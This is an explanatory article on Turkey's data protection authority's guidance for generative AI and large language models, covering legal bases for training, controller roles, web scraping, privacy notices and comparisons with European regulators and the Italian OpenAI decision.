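# Turkey's data protection guidance on generative AI and large language models

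## The Turkish data protection authority and its guidance on generative AI

Turkey's Personal Data Protection Authority has published a series of guidance documents on generative AI, which explain how existing data protection law applies to chatbots and related systems. The main one, "Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data (in 15 Questions)" (the 2025 Guide), came out on 24 November 2025. Generative AI systems learn patterns from large datasets and produce new text, images, sound, video or software code in response to a user's instruction, called a prompt. Most systems that produce text run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict likely continuations. The authority wrote the Guide chiefly for data controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data. The Guide also covers measures for parents whose children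 use these tools, according to *Personal Data Protection Agency released Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

### The authority and the Law

Turkey's data protection authority is the Kişisel Verileri Koruma Kurumu (KVKK). Turkish lawyers often also use "KVKK" for the statute the authority enforces, but here it refers only to the authority. That statute, Law No. 6698 on the Protection of Personal Data (the Law), appeared in the Official Gazette on 7 April 2016. Article 19 of the Law established the KVKK as a public body with administrative and financial autonomy, according to the audit report for 2024 by the Sayıştay, Turkey's court of accounts. The KVKK's decision-making body, the Personal Data Protection Board (the Board), rules on complaints and imposes fines.

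The Law closely resembles the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It uses the same basic terms, requires a legal basis for each act of processing, sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health or religion, and gives people rights over their data. But the Turkish parliament modelled it on the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's 1995 directive, and it lacks some of the GDPR's newer provisions. It contains no general duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written study of the risks before processing starts) and no article on joint controllers (organisations that decide the purposes and means of processing together).

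Parliament brought the Law closer to the GDPR in 2024. Law No. 7499, published on 12 March 2024, changed the rules in Article 9 on transferring data abroad, according to the accounting firm EY's *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması*, and revised the conditions for sensitive data. A regulation on transfers followed on 10 July 2024, and a KVKK guide to them on 2 January 2025. The government's programme set the third quarter of 2026 as the date for aligning the Law with the GDPR, according to EY's *2025 yılında dijital hukuk alanında yaşanan gelişmeler*, a review of the year in digital law. The 2025 Guide predates that deadline and interprets the Law as amended in 2024.

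### The documents

The KVKK had issued general recommendations on AI in 2021, before chatbots reached a mass public. Its documents on generative AI begin three years later:

- 8 November 2024: an information note on chatbots, with ChatGPT as its example (the chatbot note). Mondaq's *The Implications of Chatbots on Personal Data* describes it as a reminder to organisations about transparency, security and user awareness.
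- 24 February 2025: advice to users, which EY's *Yapay Zekâ* (2025) summarises, on keeping names, addresses and similar details out of their prompts.
- 24 November 2025: the 2025 Guide.
- 5 March 2026: *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı* (2026), on the use of generative AI tools at work, including use that the employer does not control (the workplace document, dated February 2026).
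- 12 March 2026: a document on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction.

The KVKK's guide to protecting personal data in lawyers' work, prepared with the Union of Turkish Bar Associations, came out in September 2026 (Oruç, 2026, *Avukatların Mesleki Faaliyetlerinde Kişisel Verilerin Korunmasına İlişkin Uygulama Rehberi Tanıtıldı*). Its subjects include the use of AI, client files and staff training (Ürüşan, 2026, *Yapay zekâ kullanımına sıkı denetim*). It warns that a lawyer who uploads a case file to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may be transferring personal data abroad, according to the news report *Avukatlara ChatGPT, Claude uyarısı*.

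The 2025 Guide takes part of its vocabulary from Europe. According to the law firm Gen Temizer's *Turkish DPA Publishes Guideline On Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection* (2025), the KVKK starts from its own glossary and, for terms missing there, turns to EU legislation and outside bodies. These bodies include the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities agree common positions; the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and advises them on generative AI in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025); and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a professional body. The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) offers a further comparison from outside the EU. Shared terms do not make an EDPB opinion binding in Turkey, but a company that already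 follows one will recognise most of what the KVKK asks.

### Legal force, fines and enforcement

The Law is binding, but the KVKK's documents on generative AI are not. The firm Moroğlu Arseven calls the 2025 Guide an evaluative document, and Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guidelines*, write that it interprets existing principles and adds no binding rules. They also see it as a clear indication of the KVKK's enforcement priorities, and warn that a company that ignores it is more likely to face an investigation or a fine. This forecast, from lawyers who advise companies on compliance, is sensible, but there is little enforcement so far to test it against.

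The importance of each recommendation depends on the article behind it. For example, Article 12 of the Law requires controllers to take all necessary technical and administrative measures to keep data secure. According to Gen Temizer, the KVKK lists impact assessments and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as examples of suitable measures. Skipping red teaming does not in itself break the Law, but if a company skips it and its chatbot then leaks customer records, the company will have to persuade the Board that its other precautions were adequate.

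The Law sets fines in lira for each type of breach, such as failing to inform people or to secure their data, and the amounts rise every year with an official revaluation rate. Fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million lira in the 2016 text and range from roughly 85,000 to 17 million in 2026. The maximum is about €300,000 at September 2026 exchange rates (about 56 lira to the euro), while the GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Board's other powers probably matter more to a large AI developer. It can order a controller to correct a breach, and it can halt processing or transfers abroad if they are clearly unlawful and the harm would be hard or impossible to repair.

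Recent fines concern ordinary security failures. In August 2026 the state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported that the KVKK had fined a global industrial company 1 million lira (*KVKK'dan veri ihlalini zamanında bildirmeyen şirkete 1 milyon lira ceza*, 2026). An employee in the United States had run a program downloaded from the internet, and ransomware spread to 797 of the company's servers. The company had failed to secure its data and reported the breach late. The KVKK also fined a clothing retailer 200,000 lira because its website exposed a customer's details, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *KVKK, müşteri bilgilerini internet sitesinde erişime açan satıcıya idari para cezası verdi*. Press reports of this kind mention no decision against a provider or user of generative AI, but one may exist, since the KVKK publishes only a selection of the Board's decisions.

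Turkey has no statute specific to AI, although the law firm MoFo lists a draft from June 2024. In February 2025 the KVKK's president, Faruk Bilir, addressed a committee of the TBMM, Turkey's parliament, on how the Law applies to AI systems, according to the minutes. Haberler's *KVKK Başkanı Bilir, Türkiye'de yapay zekaya özgü kanun gerektiğini söyledi* (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Bilir had called for a law on AI alone. Until parliament passes one, the 2016 Law has to cover AI systems.

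### Whether the Law applies

The Law covers the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It is neutral as to technology, so it needs no special clause for generative AI. What an organisation has to establish is whether personal data come into its system anywhere, and the KVKK's method is to follow a model through its life. The law firm KST Law sets out the stages in KST Law's *Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection In Türkiye* (2026):

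1. The developer defines the model's purpose and scope, and chooses between building a new model and starting from an existing one.
2. It collects and prepares data. The sources may be public web pages, often gathered by automated collection (web scraping), as well as users' prompts, third parties' datasets and databases of its own.
3. It trains the model and then fine-tunes it, adjusting it further for the intended use. For an LLM this may include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer.
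4. It evaluates the model's accuracy, reliability and fit with its purpose, and goes on doing so.
5. It puts the model into service, monitors it and uses the feedback to improve it.

Personal data can enter a generative AI system when the developer assembles the training set, during training and fine-tuning, and during use, through what people type and what the system returns. The KVKK also includes the extraction of new information from data already held. For example, a system that infers from someone's purchases that the person is probably pregnant has processed personal data that nobody supplied.

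It makes no difference that the developer never set out to handle personal data. KST Law reports the KVKK's position that indirect or incidental processing still falls under the Law. Consider a company that uses an LLM to summarise supply contracts. It wants the delivery dates and the prices, but the contracts carry the names and signatures of the people who concluded them, and the Law applies to those. Nor does a clean prompt settle the matter. A user may ask a question that contains no personal data and receive an answer that does, because the model learned about someone in training; the KVKK treats that as processing at the output stage. Gen Temizer draws the practical consequence that an organisation cannot judge from its inputs alone, and reports that the KVKK wants regular checks at every stage. (Whether the trained model itself contains personal data, before anyone asks it anything,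 is a separate and harder dispute.)

The Law generally does not apply to designing, building and testing a system if the developer uses only data that cannot be linked to a person. The data may have always been anonymous, such as readings from a weather station, or may be personal data that has been anonymised. Under the Law, data is anonymised only if nobody can connect it to an identifiable person, even by matching it with other data. Replacing the names in a hospital's records with code numbers is therefore not enough if admission dates and postcodes still single patients out. This wording is stricter than that of the GDPR's recitals, which cover only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use.

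According to KST Law, a developer who claims the exemption must be able to demonstrate by objective and technical criteria that the data are anonymous, and the data remain personal until anonymisation succeeds. Gen Temizer likewise says that supposedly anonymised data must be verified as anonymous. The Law therefore applies to the anonymisation itself, even if it does not apply to what comes after. According to Gürkaynak and colleagues, the KVKK would like developers to use anonymised or synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones) where they can, particularly in training and testing.

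The exemption is of little use for a general-purpose LLM. Its training text comes largely from the web, which is full of names, and a single identifiable dataset is enough to fail the "exclusively" requirement. The exemption is more useful to a company building a narrow tool, such as one that writes maintenance reports from machine readings. Even then, it covers only development. If employees enter colleagues' names into the finished tool, the Law applies to that use.

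### Who is responsible

When the Law applies, the data controller carries most of the duties. A data processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. Generative AI also involves a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which uses it in its own service or work. According to the KVKK, the controller is determined by who decides the purposes and means of the processing in practice, whatever the contract calls the parties, so neither the developer nor the deployer is always the controller or always the processor.

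The summaries agree on the test but differ slightly on its possible outcomes. KST Law lists decisions that point to a controller: which categories of data to process, which types of personal data are involved, where to collect them, and what to use the outputs for. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection Guide Published* (2025) also treats the choice of data and sources as an important factor, but adds that a developer or deployer may be neither a controller nor a processor. An example might be a developer that publishes a model for others to download and never handles the data they later put through it. That developer would have no role in their processing but would still be responsible for its own training.

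Roles can also change from one stage to the next. Suppose a bank in Istanbul offers its customers a chatbot built on a foreign company's model. The developer chose the training data before the bank was involved, so it is the controller for the training under the KVKK's criteria. The bank decides what the chatbot is for, which customer records it can use and what happens to the answers, so the bank is the controller for the conversations. The developer is the bank's processor as long as it only runs the model on the bank's instructions. If the developer also keeps the conversations to improve its next model, it is processing them for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract describes it throughout as a processor. If the bank has the developer fine-tune the model on old customer emails, the bank is the controller for that round of training.

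Buying a tool off the shelf does not shift responsibility to the seller. Gürkaynak and colleagues stress that organisations that use third parties' tools may be controllers if they determine how and for what purposes the tools process personal data. Most employers and service providers that use a commercial chatbot will determine this for at least part of their use.

Closed-access models, which a deployer can use but not inspect, are a harder case. The bank in the example probably cannot find out what data the model was trained on or whether the developer collected it lawfully. The KVKK asks for closer scrutiny here and, according to KST Law, considers how much information the deployer can get and how much control the developer has kept over decisions about the data. Both factors tend to leave responsibility for the training with the developer, but the deployer remains responsible for its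 own prompts and outputs. The KVKK sets no threshold for how much a deployer must try to find out.

European regulators have struggled with the same problem. The EDPB, in a December 2024 opinion, expects a deployer to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer unlawfully processed personal data to build the model. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the British regulator, the ICO, consulted on how to divide responsibility, including where a company buys AI as a service, and presented its views as emerging thinking. In Turkey, Gürkaynak and colleagues advise mapping where personal data flow, settling each party's role precisely and reviewing the contract with the supplier. The contract cannot decide who the controller is, but it is often the deployer's only way to get the developer to disclose anything about the training data.

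## Choosing training data and a legal basis for using it

A controller needs a legal basis for each act of processing and must also follow the principles in Article 4 of the Law. These require a specific purpose, accurate data, no more data than the purpose needs, and storage for no longer than necessary. A legal basis does not excuse a breach of these principles. For example, a retailer breaks the Law if it collects customers' dates of birth without needing them, even if every customer has validly consented to a chatbot.

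### Purpose, quantity and storage

The controller must state its purpose first, because otherwise it cannot judge how much data it needs or how long to keep it. According to Gen Temizer, the KVKK regards "to use in our GenAI systems" and "to develop our database" as breaches of Article 4 because neither phrase gives a clear and specific purpose. "Developing the GenAI model" is also too broad. The KVKK wants a distinct purpose for each stage of the model's life, and the developer must be able to show why that stage needs personal data. "Fine-tuning the chatbot on last year's return requests so that it applies our returns policy correctly" would probably pass, because it is specific enough to show that some data, such as customers' surnames, is unnecessary.

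Gürkaynak and colleagues report that the KVKK rejects the argument that AI's technical needs justify indiscriminate data collection. According to Bener Law Office's *Guide On Generative Artificial Intelligence And The Protection Of Personal Data* (2025), a controller should not gather data on the assumption that it may need them later. This rule is hard to follow for developers of general-purpose LLMs, who collect as much text as they can because they do not know what users will ask. The summaries mention no exception for these developers.

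Most companies will be more tempted to use data they already hold, such as ten years of customer emails. Gürkaynak and colleagues report a warning against "function creep", in which data collected for a limited purpose gradually end up in AI systems that serve broader or unrelated purposes. Training is unlawful if it is incompatible with the original purpose. The GDPR lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes and the consequences for the people whose data are used. The Law has no such list, so it is safer in Turkey to treat training as a new purpose that needs its own legal basis.

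The controller also has to check the data it chooses. Gen Temizer reports that developers, providers and users should all take steps to find and remove misleading or unverifiable information in training sets. The KVKK recommends using only datasets from reliable sources and regularly verifying even internal ones. Bener Law Office adds that the data should be current and representative, to reduce false and discriminatory outputs. A company can check 20,000 of its own customer emails this way, but a developer training on a large part of the web cannot verify every statement about a person, so for that developer the advice amounts to choosing sources carefully and filtering them.

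A bill could make some of this advice binding. According to Moroğlu Arseven's *Turkish Data Protection Law Roundup 2026* (2026), members of parliament received a proposal dated 7 November 2025 that would require the datasets behind AI systems to meet standards of security, non-discrimination and lawfulness. The proposal had not become law when the roundup appeared.

The KVKK expects controllers to set a clear and justifiable retention period for each training set that contains personal data, and to regularly review what they still hold. Many companies can add training sets to documents they already keep. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a practice guide by the Istanbul firm Yazıcıoğlu Legal, explains that controllers who must enter the public register, VERBIS, must also keep an inventory of their processing and a retention and destruction policy. Under Turkish criminal law,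 a person responsible for data who fails to delete or anonymise them after the statutory retention period can be imprisoned for one to two years. Deleting a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### The legal bases

Article 5 of the Law allows processing with explicit consent, or without it on any of seven other grounds. Three of these seldom help with generative AI: a statute that expressly provides for the processing, the protection of someone's life or physical integrity, and the establishment or defence of a legal right. A legal obligation on the controller rarely helps either, because few laws oblige anyone to train a chatbot. That leaves consent and three others:

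- **Contract:** the controller needs the data of the parties in order to conclude or perform a contract between them.
- **Data made public:** the person concerned has published the data.
- **Legitimate interest:** the processing is necessary for the controller's own legitimate interest and does not harm the person's fundamental rights and freedoms. *Kişisel Verilerin İşlenme Şartları*, a Turkish table of the legal bases, gives the example of an employer that processes data to run a bonus scheme.

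According to Bener Law Office, the KVKK advises controllers to ask for explicit consent only if no other legal basis is available. In its general guidance, the KVKK calls it misleading and an abuse of rights to rely on consent when another basis would do. The person would reasonably believe that saying no stops the processing, when the controller could continue on the other basis.

Gürkaynak and colleagues write that the KVKK also doubts whether consent to training can be informed and freely given in many cases, because these systems are large and complex and nobody can foresee all their later uses. They suggest contract or legitimate interest as alternatives. According to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, a controller that does ask for consent has to tell people not only that it uses generative AI, but also the type of system, the purpose, the nature of the resulting data, and whether third parties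 will see that data. If the consent turns out to be invalid, everything the controller did based on it may be unlawful too, and by then the data may be embedded in the model's parameters.

Developers would not need a legal basis under Article 5 if their processing fell within one of the Law's exemptions. These cover processing for scientific purposes, within limits such as respect for privacy, and processing for research, planning and statistics through anonymisation. Chambers, discussing health data, advises against relying on the scientific exemption because the Law does not define scientific research, the KVKK has taken no clear position, and the work is often commercial. The same doubts apply to a company training a product it plans to sell.

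### A retailer's chatbot

A Turkish clothing retailer, for example, might have a chatbot on its website that uses a foreign company's LLM to answer customers' questions about sizes, deliveries and returns. According to Gen Temizer, the KVKK distinguishes four operations in running an LLM, each of which may need its own legal basis: using prompts to run the model, using prompts to develop it, using outputs to personalise the interaction, and using outputs to develop the model. Gen Temizer's list does not give a legal basis for any of them, so the retailer would have to work that out from the Law.

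*Prompts used to answer.* The retailer can usually rely on its contract with the customer as the legal basis. When a customer asks where a coat is, the chatbot needs the order number to find the parcel. A visitor asking about sizes before buying is a less certain case, but the basis also covers steps directly related to concluding a contract. It does not cover people outside the contract. If the customer wants the coat sent to a sister, the retailer needs another basis for using the sister's address. Legitimate interest fits, because the use is small and she would expect it. Explicit consent is the wrong choice for an ordinary delivery question, because a customer who refused it would still be entitled to the coat.

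The retailer cannot rely on its contract with customers as the legal basis for using their prompts to improve the model, because it can deliver coats without training a model. It could argue legitimate interest if it is correcting a specific fault, such as a chatbot that keeps misreading return deadlines, and if it removes names and order numbers, deletes the transcripts soon afterwards and lets customers opt out. That argument is much weaker if the retailer stores every conversation in case it proves useful. Explicit consent is possible if customers have a real choice and understand what they are agreeing to.

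If the LLM's supplier wants the prompts for its own next model, it is the controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The retailer also needs a basis for handing the prompts over. The GDPR allows a controller to rely on a third party's legitimate interest, but the Law mentions only the controller's own, so the retailer cannot rely only on the supplier's wish for more data.

*Outputs used to personalise.* Suppose the chatbot records that a customer takes a size 42 and prefers wool. Using this to answer the customer's next question is a modest step that legitimate interest could arguably cover. For behavioural or targeted advertising, however, Chambers reports that the KVKK in principle requires prior explicit consent. It also mentions an unpublished decision that allowed legitimate interest in specific cases, but the reasoning isn't public, so a retailer would be unwise to rely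 on it. Consent must also be freely given. The KVKK generally considers consent invalid when a website makes access conditional on accepting cookies and offers no fair alternative. It would probably also object to a chatbot that answers delivery questions only for customers who accept personalised offers.

*Outputs used to improve the model.* Contract again does not work as a legal basis, for the same reason. The retailer could argue legitimate interest if employees correct a sample of answers and it fine-tunes the model on the corrected versions. But outputs can contain false statements about customers, and they can name people who never used the chatbot, such as a shop assistant a customer has complained about. The customer's consent does not cover the shop assistant. The best option is to anonymise the answers before using them, since the model needs to learn the returns policy, not the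 details of individual customers' returns. Training on properly anonymised answers then needs no legal basis.

### Published and scraped data

Developers of large models get most of their training data from the web, and the Law seems at first to favour them. Unlike the GDPR, it has a separate legal basis for processing ordinary personal data that people have made public. *Kişisel Verilerin İşlenme Şartları* gives the example of a homeowner who puts contact details in an advertisement to sell a house.

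The Board has interpreted this basis narrowly, and in decision 2019/331 it limited the use of such data to the purpose for which the person published them. A buyer may therefore call a number that a homeowner published to sell a house, but a developer may not add it to a training set. The basis also covers only what people publish about themselves, so it excludes newspaper reports about them and photographs posted by their friends. It could support training on text that people released expressly for training, but such text is a tiny part of the web. Mondaq's *Recent Developments in Turkish Data Protection Law* also reports the KVKK's view that developers cannot freely use publicly available data for training.

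That leaves legitimate interest. Moroğlu Arseven's *The Guideline on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data* explains the KVKK's reasoning, which uses social media posts as an example. A controller must always balance its interest against people's fundamental rights, a rule the KVKK takes from the Board's decision 2019/78, which concerned a request to use, on the basis of legitimate interest, data that a controller had processed to meet a legal obligation. If a developer collects public posts to train a model, and this goes beyond what the people who wrote them could reasonably expect, the balance tips against the developer because the model may allow someone to reconstruct or re-profile individuals from their data. For example, a person may have mentioned an employer in one post, a neighbourhood in another and a divorce in a third. Each detail was harmless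 on its own, but a system that has collected all three can combine them.

KST LAW's *Quick Read* (2026) describes the limit differently, saying that legitimate interest is unavailable if the processing leads to adverse effects on individuals. On this account, a developer could try to show that its filters prevent harm, whereas on Moroğlu Arseven's account, what people expected is decisive, and the developer could be unable to rely on legitimate interest even if nobody was harmed. Neither summary settles whether training on social media posts always exceeds people's expectations. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 surely did not expect it, but someone who writes on a public forum in 2026, under terms that mention AI training, may well expect it. Chambers remarks that a few statements in the 2025 Guide could cause uncertainty in practice but does not identify them. The statement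 on this limit is plausibly one of them.

KST LAW also reports that scraping calls for a data protection impact assessment where relevant. The Law may apply to developers outside Turkey. It does not define its territorial scope, but according to Chambers the KVKK has applied it to foreign controllers whose processing has effects in Turkey or targets people there. Under Turkish criminal law, obtaining personal data unlawfully carries two to four years in prison. How the criminal offences interact with the Law is unclear because there is no established case law.

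### Special category data

Sensitive data need a basis from Article 6 instead, which does not include contract or legitimate interest. Besides explicit consent, its list includes express provision in a law, the protection of life, legal claims, certain duties in employment and social security, and healthcare. None of these alternatives to consent fits a retailer or a general-purpose developer well. Article 6 also covers data that people have made public, but only for uses consistent with their purpose in publishing it. The Board set the same limit for ordinary data, but for sensitive data the limit is in the statute itself. For example, a patient who describes an illness on a support forum intends to reach other patients, not to supply training data.

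The categories are wider than a European lawyer might expect, and include dress and appearance, and membership of associations. According to Moroğlu Arseven, the KVKK's February 2025 guidelines treat the statutory list as closed, so nobody can extend it by analogy, but the KVKK interprets the items on it broadly. It counts the clinic where someone has an appointment and the blood type on an old identity card as health data, and being apolitical as a political opinion.

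The guidelines distinguish between "necessary" and "mandatory" processing in Article 6. Processing is "necessary" if it is reasonable and proportionate and has a concrete link to its purpose. It is "mandatory" only if no alternative method exists and public or societal reasons make it inevitable, a standard that improving a chatbot will rarely meet.

The retailer can trigger these rules unintentionally. A customer who asks for maternity trousers in a size that allows for swelling has disclosed something about her health. If the chatbot stores "pregnant" in her profile and offers her baby clothes next month, the retailer probably needs her explicit consent. The simplest solution is to answer the question and store nothing. Filtering is the only realistic precaution for a developer that scrapes the web, and the Law contains no exception for sensitive data that the filter misses. Moroğlu Arseven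 reports that the KVKK considers such data high-risk in generative AI and requires enhanced safeguards, but these do not replace a legal basis.

### The European test

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, accepts that legitimate interest can support both the development and the use of an AI model, if the controller passes three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. Building a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
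2. The processing must be necessary. It fails if the developer could reach the same goal with less personal data or none.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest.

In the third step the EDPB, like the KVKK, asks what people could reasonably expect. It considers whether the data were public, the privacy settings of the site they came from, the person's relationship with the controller, and the possible later uses of the model. Describing a use in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people could reasonably expect it. If people's interests and rights outweigh the developer's interests, extra safeguards, such as leaving out certain sources or offering an unconditional opt-out, may still change the result.

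The French authority, the CNIL, turned this into practical instructions for developers in June 2025. It does not regard scraping as unlawful in itself. It expects developers to define in advance what they will collect, delete irrelevant data promptly, and avoid sites whose operators object to scraping through technical signals such as a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated programs should not visit. It also recommends excluding sites where scraping would be especially intrusive because they hold sensitive information, and letting people object before training begins.

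The Turkish position is therefore stricter in wording. In the KVKK's best-known example, legitimate interest fails, while the EDPB and the CNIL explain how a developer might rely on it successfully. It is harder to show that the results differ, because both sides rely on reasonable expectations, and a developer that scraped every social media profile it could reach would probably lose in France as well as in Turkey. The difference would matter more for a developer that filters its data, respects objections and avoids sensitive sites, because it could point to a published list of measures in France but would have to persuade the Board without one in Turkey. For sensitive data, the Law is also stricter in substance, since it ties the use of published data to the person's intention in publishing them, while the GDPR requires only that the person manifestly made them public.

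The EDPB has also considered the later use of unlawfully trained models. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful. If another company deploys the model, its check on the developer should cover whether a court or authority has found a breach. If the developer truly anonymised the model before deployment, the earlier breach does not affect its later use. In serious cases an authority can order the deletion of the dataset or the model. The summaries of the 2025 Guide include no comparable scheme. The Board would have to rely on its general powers, and a Turkish company that deploys a foreign model has little guidance on when the developer's breach affects its own legal position.

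European law may become more permissive. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test, safeguards and an unconditional right to object. It also proposed a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite efforts to keep them out. Neither change takes effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. If the exception became law, a developer with a few stray medical details in its training data could have a defence in the EU that the Law does not offer in Turkey. The Turkish government, which plans to align the Law with the GDPR, would then have to decide which version of the GDPR to follow. Separately, the EDPB announced in December 2024 that it was preparing guidelines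 on web scraping, which would address the practice in more detail than the opinion does.

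## Informing people, governing staff use and sending data abroad

A controller with a valid legal basis must still tell people what it does with their data. Article 10 of the Law imposes this duty, and the KVKK's general handbook on it is *Aydınlatma Yükümlülüğünün Yerine Getirilmesi Rehberi* (2019). For a company with a chatbot, the duty arises before the customer types the first message.

### What a notice must contain

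Under Article 10, an information notice must state:

- who the controller is, and who represents it, if anyone
- the purposes of the processing
- who may receive the data, and why
- how the controller collects the data, and on what legal basis
- the person's rights under Article 11, such as having wrong data corrected

A KVKK communiqué of March 2018 adds two rules that matter for AI. A controller must give a new notice before using data for a new purpose, and it may not use wording that leaves room for purposes that might arise later. For example, if a retailer has told customers that it uses their messages to answer them and later decides to fine-tune the model on those messages, it must first inform them again.

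The 2025 Guide applies these rules to generative AI. According to Bener Law Office, users must clearly know when they are dealing with a generative AI system, and notices must disclose where the data come from, including web scraping. Gürkaynak and colleagues add that notices must also cover the types of data, the risks to the people concerned and, as far as possible, the logic of the system. The KVKK accepts that fully explaining the algorithm may not be feasible, but expects a genuine effort to avoid vague statements. "We use AI to improve your experience" would presumably be too vague. A short notice can be more informative, for example "We send your question and your order record to a language model, which composes a reply and can get facts wrong."

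Only the developer knows where the original training data came from, so it has to explain the scraping. The retailer can describe its own use of the chatbot, and must name the sources itself if it fine-tunes the model on its own records.

In the EU, the AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The KVKK treats this disclosure as part of data protection, so a Turkish company should make it even when its chatbot is obviously a machine.

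### How notices go wrong

The Board addressed badly drafted notices of every kind in decision 2026/347 of 18 February 2026, published in the Official Gazette on 24 March. Gide's *New Decision of the Turkish Personal Data Protection Board* lists the errors the Board sees most often.

One of the most frequent mistakes is to merge the privacy notice with a request for consent. A retailer does this if its chatbot opens with a single "I accept" button that covers both the notice and consent to personalised offers. The two texts may share a page, but each needs its own heading and declaration. If the processing does not rest on explicit consent, the controller should give only the notice.

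A related error is to ask people to approve the notice itself. A notice informs people, so they have nothing to agree to. The controller may ask them to confirm "I have read and I understand" but not "I have read and I accept".

The Board also objects to notices that companies copy from one another. Chatbots make copying riskier, because two shops with identical chat windows may use different suppliers in different countries. Gide gives the example of wording that suggests a transfer abroad when none takes place. A retailer that copies a notice from a company with its own servers in Turkey could make the opposite mistake and fail to disclose a real transfer.

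Notices can be too vague or too long. A controller can shorten a notice by writing "your rights under Article 11 of the Law" instead of reproducing the article, but it must clearly state the categories of data, the purposes and the legal bases. In *Principle Decision of the Personal Data Protection Board on the Separate Preparation*, Mutlu (2026) also stresses the need to state the purposes and legal bases clearly.

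These rules carry more weight than the advice in the KVKK's guides. According to Mondaq, the Board counts them among the technical and administrative measures that Article 12 requires, and it will act against controllers that ignore them under Article 18, which covers fines. The maximum fine for breaching Article 12 is ten times the maximum for failing to inform people under Article 10, so a bad notice could lead to a much larger fine.

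Notices should include more information under the 2025 Guide but be shorter under the decision. The practical solution is a two-layer notice, with the essentials in the chat window and the rest behind a link.

### A notice for the retailer's chatbot

Before the customer can type, the clothing retailer's chat window might show: "You are chatting with an automated assistant, not a person. Its answers can be wrong. Please do not enter health details or card numbers. Read how we use your data." The link would lead to a page with these points:

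- **Controller:** the retailer's full company name and address.
- **Data:** the customer's messages, order number and delivery details, and technical data such as the IP address.
- **Purposes and legal bases:** answering questions about an order, on the basis of the contract; correcting specific faults in the chatbot, on the basis of legitimate interest, after removing names and order numbers.
- **Collection:** automatically through the chat window, and from the retailer's order records.
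- **Recipients:** the LLM's supplier, by name and country, which receives the messages in order to generate answers.
- **Storage:** for example, deletion of transcripts after 30 days.
- **Rights:** "your rights under Article 11 of the Law", with an address for requests.

Article 10 does not mention storage periods, but the KVKK expects chatbot providers to disclose them, according to Mondaq's summary of the chatbot note. The request for consent to personalised offers belongs in a separate text. If the supplier also trains its own models on the messages, the retailer has to disclose this as a separate purpose of the transfer.

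### People who never open the chat window

A developer can inform its customers more easily than the people whose data it scrapes from the web. It usually has no way to contact those people, and many of them do not know that the model exists.

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data directly from the person, as in a chat. It requires the controller to disclose more than Article 10 of Turkey's data protection law does, including storage periods, details of transfers outside the EU and the right to complain to an authority. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere. The controller must then also disclose the source, normally within a month. Article 14 exempts controllers if informing everyone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

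In May 2024, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce published preliminary views on how these articles apply to an LLM. National authorities had formed the taskforce a year earlier to coordinate their investigations of OpenAI. It accepted that a developer usually cannot inform each person whose data it scrapes, so a developer that meets all the exemption's conditions could rely on it. Article 13 applies in full to data that users type in, and the taskforce thought it particularly important to tell users that their input may be used for training. In February 2025, the EDPB extended the taskforce's remit to AI enforcement in general, according to EY.

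The Law does not exempt controllers from informing people when doing so would take disproportionate effort. If a controller obtains data from a source other than the person concerned, the 2018 communiqué requires it to inform that person within a reasonable time. Article 28 of the Law removes this duty for data that people have made public themselves, if the processing is proportionate and respects the Law's purpose and principles. This exception probably helps scrapers very little, because the Board interprets "made public" narrowly.

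Read literally, the Law would require a developer that scrapes the Turkish web to inform millions of people, but the KVKK does not seem to expect this. Bener Law Office reports that the KVKK demands "transparent and accessible privacy notices" about sources, which a developer could provide by publishing one on its website. A developer in Turkey that did so would be relying on the KVKK's interpretation of the Law, whereas one in Europe could cite an exemption in the GDPR.

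### The Italian decision on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the best-known European decision on this subject in December 2024, when it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users.

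In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome later described the first charge more narrowly, as a failure to prove that OpenAI had identified a legal basis before it began processing. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had gaps in its privacy policy, did not check users' ages, had not notified the regulator of a data breach in March 2023, and had not run an information campaign it had earlier been ordered to run.

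OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The court examined only the first ground, which concerned the Garante's competence.

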